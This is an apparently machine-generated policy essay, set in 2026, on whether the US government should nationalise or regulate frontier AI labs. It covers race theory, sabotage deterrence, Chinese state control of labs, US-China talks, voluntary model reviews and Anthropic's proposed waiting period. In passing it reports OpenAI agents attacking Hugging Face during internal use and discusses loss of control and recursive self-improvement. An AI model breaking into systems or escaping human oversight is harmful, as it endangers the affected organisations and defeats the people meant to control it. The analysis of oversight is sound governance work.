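Despite its name, the programme would leave the companies privately owned. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

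The commissioners reasoned that whoever leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. They found that the United States led in AI models and computing but that China was advancing rapidly, and concluded that Washington should pay to stay ahead. Their weakest assumption is that government money and priority would extend the lead. Private investors have since provided enormous sums without a national programme, and a DX priority rating has little force over chip factories in Taiwan. The commission's key findings on AI describe Chinese investment and military uses such as drones, but no Chinese race to AGI, so an American programme to win such a race might start one.

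A full takeover could slow the labs down, as Allard warned, and give Chinese labs time to catch up. Aschenbrenner makes the better argument for a takeover, that tighter security would stop China from getting ahead by stealing the labs' secrets. A project that kept its secrets could stay ahead for longer than one that leaked them, even if it moved more slowly.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is too dangerous to enter, for three reasons:

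- **War:** China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents. They might attack data centres or chip factories before it finished, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.
- **Loss of control:** The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it.
- **Power at home:** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies.

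Secrecy would not remove the risk of a Chinese attack. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, China keeps up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might hold back. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. China might not notice how close the project was to success, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

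They conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only if it expected the other to race. The table applies their illustrative payoffs to the two countries. It follows their definition of the dilemma because their own table, read in the usual order, has the 0 and the 2 swapped.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
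| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States' expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement work.

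The paper's weakest premise is that being left behind is hardly worse than racing. The table puts the difference at one point, although the paper also says that a government would regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst case. Another example in the paper shows how much this matters. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. They would hold back only if they put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, and inspections would have to be very good to make them more than 90% sure of China's restraint.

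### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead expect the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang led Scale AI at the time and is now chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the race.

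Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it can dominate them, and if it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, by secretly sabotaging its training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. If every government knows this, none will dare to try for dominance. To keep this balance stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

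The argument assumes that a nuclear power would believe the threat, which is doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as precedents Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States did neither, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons. Governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Tennessee would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed country.

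Cyber sabotage is more believable, but engineers could often restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. It is also unclear when a rival should act, because AI improves gradually and has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no purely technical fix. War might start over Taiwan instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

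Neither of these arguments depends much on who owns the labs. Hendrycks and colleagues say several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way with corporate money, and a private lab close to superintelligence would frighten Beijing too. A takeover would make the danger worse if officials announced they were seeking dominance. It would also concentrate the work at fewer sites, so one attack could do more damage. But an attack on a government laboratory would be more obviously an attack on the United States, which might deter China.

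### How China directs its AI companies

China might respond to an American takeover by nationalising its own labs, but its government already has much of the control that a takeover would bring. It uses several methods, most of which the Cairo Review describes:

- **Registration:** Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Officials therefore have a form of release authority that Washington lacks.
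- **Computing:** The agency that oversees state-owned companies is pressing them to invest more in computing. The latest five-year plan also covers the leasing of computing capacity and a national system to monitor and distribute it.
- **Procurement:** Government bodies and state-owned companies are large customers, and can require suppliers to meet official standards and tests.
- **Joint projects:** Officials bring private labs into consortia with state-owned companies and national laboratories.
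- **Party channels:** The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies, and officials can also give informal instructions.

The Chinese state sometimes also buys small stakes in companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got a board seat. This gave the state more say over the subsidiary than 5% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would give the US government over Anthropic.

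Chinese officials also have a reason to avoid outright seizure. The Cairo Review makes much the same point about Chinese labs as Allard made about Anthropic. They depend on elite engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, and a nationalised lab could fall behind. The essay expects Beijing to consider harder measures in five situations:

1. A company whose model the state cannot do without resists official guidance.
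2. A model contributes to a serious cyber attack, a biological threat or large-scale unrest.
3. A war or crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
5. Labs slip out of official control by using foreign data centres or foreign capital.

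Even then, the essay predicts that officials will begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and more Party involvement. China's commerce ministry followed this pattern in January 2026 when it opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The ministry used its rules on exports and foreign investment and did not need to own the company.

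The fourth situation mirrors a Chinese breakthrough, which is one of the essay's triggers for an American takeover. A large advance in either country could therefore lead the other to take control of its own labs, whether or not the first country had nationalised any labs.

### How each country sees the other's partnerships

According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that each country will treat the other's partnerships with AI companies as proof of militarisation. It reports that Chinese analysts see such proof in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and in the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency. It also says that Americans often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalised.

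The essay does not quote the Chinese analysts, so it gives little evidence for their views. The claim about American views is easier to confirm, because the USCC described some of China's AI projects as "ostensibly private" and all 12 commissioners approved that wording.

These beliefs are partly correct. Anthropic's engineers are helping with cyber operations against China, so a Chinese official would be right to call this military work, but wrong to conclude that Washington commands the company, which spent much of 2026 suing the government. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. However, in 2025 a US official accused DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese labs, of helping the military. The Chinese army could also use any model that anyone can download, even if a private company owns it.

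If Beijing already sees the American labs as arms of the state, critics of a formal takeover overestimate how much it would provoke Beijing, and they may also overestimate how much keeping the labs private reassures it.

A takeover might do more harm to America's position in other countries. The Cairo Review expects foreign governments and companies to find open Chinese models more attractive if Washington can restrict American ones without explanation, as it did with Fable 5. If the US government owned the labs, every foreign customer would have to consider the risk of such restrictions, and the United States could lose users to China even if it still had the best models.

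### Whether state control would make a slowdown easier

A government could stop its own project with one order, without passing a law or persuading several companies to cooperate. If both countries had a single national project, only two governments would need to agree. This is the best argument that nationalisation could reduce the danger of a race.

But governments can also make private companies obey a treaty, as they do when inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit privately owned chemical plants. State ownership does not guarantee honesty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then expanded a secret state programme to make them. China's government can probably already order its private labs to stop. In the United States, where pre-release testing is voluntary, Congress could pass a law giving the government a similar power.

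Checking that the other country has stopped is harder. In their research on technologies with both civilian and military uses, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements work best when inspectors can tell the two uses apart, and when the technology is not so widespread in the armed forces and the economy that inspections would reveal other secrets. Drawing on this research, Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the finished system.

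That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies build their most capable models for paying customers as well as for the military. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

A takeover could help foreign inspectors if it moved all the most dangerous work to one site. But if the same project also supplied the army and intelligence agencies, its managers would have strong reasons to keep the inspectors out. A national project could more easily obey an order to stop, but would probably find it harder to prove that it had.

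### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI risks while America's leading labs were still private. In late September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

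InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in the other country.

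OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until days after it had ended, which shows why reporting rules would not be enough. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until someone discovered the attack. A government-owned lab that monitored its agents equally badly would have the same problem.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in "major military actions", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*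 reported.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the summit includes this understanding. The Chinese state news agency's account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was also less specific, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but it is harder to hold either government to it.

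None of these results would slow AI development in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement might be close to the most that current US-China relations allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said after the summit that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

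## Whether voluntary partnership has given government enough control

The US government got most of its concessions from AI companies in 2026 by asking for them. The companies let officials test their models, agreed to outside audits and signed a public promise to regulate themselves. The clearest use of legal force over a release came in June, when an export order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

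### Testing and early access

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements since 2024 with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Participation is voluntary, and xAI, Google and Microsoft had also joined by June 2026, according to a Cairo Review essay. The department soon removed its page announcing the new members, which suggests, according to the essay, how sensitive the subject was inside the government.

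Meta was not among the five. Testing before release matters most for a developer that publishes its model weights, as Meta has done, because nobody can recall the copies. A voluntary scheme cannot make an unwilling developer take part.

The executive order of June 2026 kept this approach. The White House withdrew the first version in late May, and Trump signed a slightly different one a few weeks later. During the 30 days of voluntary access, officials can run classified tests, and the government promises to keep what it learns confidential.

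Companies may be less free to decline than the order suggests. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives already believed officials expected early access and regular consultation about major launches. Declining would be risky for a company that sells to the government or needs export licences. This gives officials some influence, but without rules, a company cannot tell how much it has to disclose, and officials cannot count on seeing a model if its developer feels able to refuse.

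### The restriction on Fable 5

The government restricted Fable 5 over a suspected jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, but offered no evidence or details. According to press reports cited by the Cairo Review, the warning came from Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that supplies much of Anthropic's computing.

Export law covers transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, so Americans lost access too. The Commerce Department soon lifted the order. Because the evidence is still classified or disputed, outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction prevented an attack or only interrupted a business.

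It is also unclear who made the decision. The Cairo Review suggests that several agencies took part, probably including the National Security Agency, and that cloud providers, labs, intelligence officials and the White House improvised the process. This is an outside analyst's inference, written within weeks of the event. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic had no fixed procedure for seeing or answering the evidence against its model.

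Amazon's warning is more believable because, as a large shareholder in Anthropic, it had a lot to lose from a restriction. However, it also sells its own AI models, so it could also have gained from one. A company in this position can be a useful source of information, but officials need their own means of checking what it tells them.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra went through a voluntary review by the administration. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber abilities, which the company says calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Altman confirmed the review in early September, calling it productive and noting that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

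Neither side has said what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The White House does not plan to publish the framework it used. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the hacking tests would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But it is much harder to see why the White House should keep the procedure secret, including who makes the final judgement and what happens if the company disagrees.

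Like any test before release, the review also left out earlier internal use, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promised to monitor themselves and hire outside auditors. Their leaders signed it at a White House meeting on 29 September, and the government has no legal power to enforce it. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

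The Accord may have a little more legal force than that phrase suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that claimed to be keeping its promises while ignoring them. The company could avoid this by openly withdrawing from the Accord.

Five days later Trump announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It is separate from the task force that the Justice Department set up in November.

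The Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks, examine existing laws and recommend what the government should do, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. As of the start of December, the Force does not appear to have published any findings or made any public decision about a model.

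Clayton has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI, and he rejects a pause. He compares his approach with the early days of aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety. The comparison weakens his case, because aviation officials can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground one already in service, rather than wait for a crash and leave the victims to sue.

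### Speed, consistency and independence

Officials can act quickly when they already have a suitable legal power, as the Fable 5 order shows. Otherwise the government has moved much more slowly than the companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei. By then, the Super Intelligence Force was less than halfway through the time allowed for its first report.

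Washington has also treated models differently. It delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Tom's Hardware reported, and restricted Fable 5 after its release. Astra, which OpenAI rated as more dangerous than any of its earlier models, passed a review with no publicly known restriction. The difference may be justified, since OpenAI had strengthened Astra's safeguards and officials may have learned from the earlier cases. But OpenAI was also on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which of these factors mattered.

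The officials who judge the models have other interests in them. The Commerce Department runs CAISI and controls exports, but also promotes American AI abroad. On the day Altman spoke to Axios about the review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick interviewed him on stage in front of foreign ministers whom the administration was trying to win over. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that use the models, and has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A finding that delayed a leading American model would therefore be unwelcome to the officials who received it, though none of this shows that anyone softened a test result.

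Outside evaluators are meant to help with this, but they depend on the companies for access. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators close to employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the evaluators have not received everything this implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Mowshowitz is a frequent critic of the labs, but he praises the original commitment and does not accuse them of bad faith. If anything, that makes his complaint more worrying, because even a well-meaning company can scale back a promise within three months.

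### The companies ask for binding rules

Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency, and it supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose more about their models. In June 2026 it called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency with power to block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Claude Mythos Preview changed Amodei's mind because its hacking abilities had shown that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

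The June framework applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse.

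In September Amodei still wanted companies to set voluntary standards alongside the slower work of passing a law. According to The Indian Express, he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. David Sacks disagreed, writing that the tech leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He is right that a company can delay its own model, but doing so alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

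Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as legislation. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, including Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI down. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a draft bill as a statement of what its author wants. If Anthropic begins with a weak draft, Congress is unlikely to strengthen it.

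Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he now wants progress to slow down, and sets out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

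- **Risk assessments:** A developer must assess a frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It must disclose serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits:** Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, officials can block its release, training or internal use, following a defined procedure.
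- **Embedded evaluators:** Developers must admit them.
- **A waiting period:** The responsible agency can extend the suggested 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next one.
- **Standards that rise with ability:** If a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, officials can stop its training or deployment.

The fifth principle gives officials more power than the second, which would require them to show that a model posed an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, as Portfolio points out, they would only have to show that safeguards were missing, even if nobody had identified an immediate danger. That seems sensible for a technology whose worst failures might come without warning, but it makes the choice of ability levels extremely important.

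Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. This would preserve the lawsuits that Clayton relies on and add a way to act before harm occurs.

Other companies are moving in a similar direction at different speeds. OpenAI has called for shared limits on superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says there is no way forward without regulation, and that the country still lacks a regulator with enough technical skill. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Suleyman thinks DeepMind does not yet share the others' position on audits and slowing down.

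### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people. Amodei says no model can do this yet but that one may be able to soon. A compulsory wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next.

The more a lab's newest model speeds up research, the more the wait would slow the lab. Suppose research goes *k* times as fast with the newest model as with its predecessor, and the next model needs 120 days of work with the newest one. During a wait of *w* days, the lab uses the older model and completes only *w*/*k* days' worth of that work. The wait therefore adds *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days to the project.

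| Wait | Days added if the newest model doubles research speed | Days added if it makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 | 13 |
| 60 days | 30 | 54 |
| 90 days | 45 | 81 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the rule might work as a speed limit. It slows labs only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, and more as AI takes over the work. A lab whose models could design a successor in a week would lose almost the full length of the delay.

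A developer could get round the wait in two ways. It could keep improving its systems with the last model that had completed the wait, which might itself be very capable. It could also train a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and argue that none was "much more capable". Somebody would have to measure the difference, and the industry has only begun to discuss a common standard for doing so.

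Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that he said the delay could grow over time. Safety and security research is exempt, as long as Anthropic has found the model safe to use internally. The company has also postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

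These drawbacks are real. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google's run of releases that autumn suggests Anthropic's example has not been enough to slow everyone. Amodei says a single company abandoning its promises is enough to endanger the public, which is his main reason for wanting a law.

### Objections from several directions

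Some critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already produced one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every country and company took part. The question is fair because only one of Amodei's three reasons against a pause depends on China.

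Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's response to the essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei agrees that laws are needed, but he disagrees with Casar and Sanders about whether a company should ever build such a system, even with every safeguard in place.

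Sacks has attacked compulsory approval. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for their tests (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He pointed out that the regulators of aircraft and medicines take years to approve new products. But regulators can move faster, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it authorised the first Covid vaccine about three weeks after Pfizer applied. A law could set a deadline for each review, and the voluntary channel already works with a 30-day period.

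Sacks makes a more specific complaint about smaller firms, which is that the draft bill would add up the computing used for a model's original training and for later adjustments. A startup that adjusted a large open model could then cross the 10²⁵ threshold without having done much training itself, and would face the same audits as OpenAI. The June framework would have excluded most startups, because it applied only to companies that also had large revenue or research spending. If the draft lacked that condition, the fault is serious, but Congress could easily fix it by adding the condition.

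Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company would end up policing its competitors. The article overstates this by saying that Anthropic and its associates control all of these institutions, but AI safety is a small field in which many people share funders and former employers. If the government chose and paid the evaluators, as it does bank examiners, most of this objection would no longer apply.

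Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. A law that let officials block AI models could be abused, as Anthropic knows better than most companies. But officials blocked Fable 5 without such a law, on evidence they did not publish. A statute with a defined procedure, written reasons and a right of appeal would give companies more protection than they have now.

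### Whether the rules will become law, and what remains untested

Portfolio, drawing on Axios, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was still no new law or serious enforcement. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote.

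Those majorities are not large enough to pass a law against Trump's wishes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Democrats have also not decided which committees would handle AI, and some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from them. States may well act first. Some already require risk assessments for commercially released models, and Democrats have just won full control of six more state governments.

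No company has yet openly defied a release decision backed by law, so it is hard to know how much control even a binding rule would give. Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order but obeyed it, and the order lasted only a short time. The company would have had much more reason to fight an order that kept its best model off the market for a year. A company in that position might sue, or it might keep using the model internally, and officials would depend on evaluators or whistleblowers to find out about that use.

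The voluntary reviews are just as hard to judge, because their successes would also be secret. The public saw a short statement that Astra had been reviewed and, soon afterwards, its release. It would have seen the same whether or not officials had persuaded OpenAI to fix a dangerous flaw.
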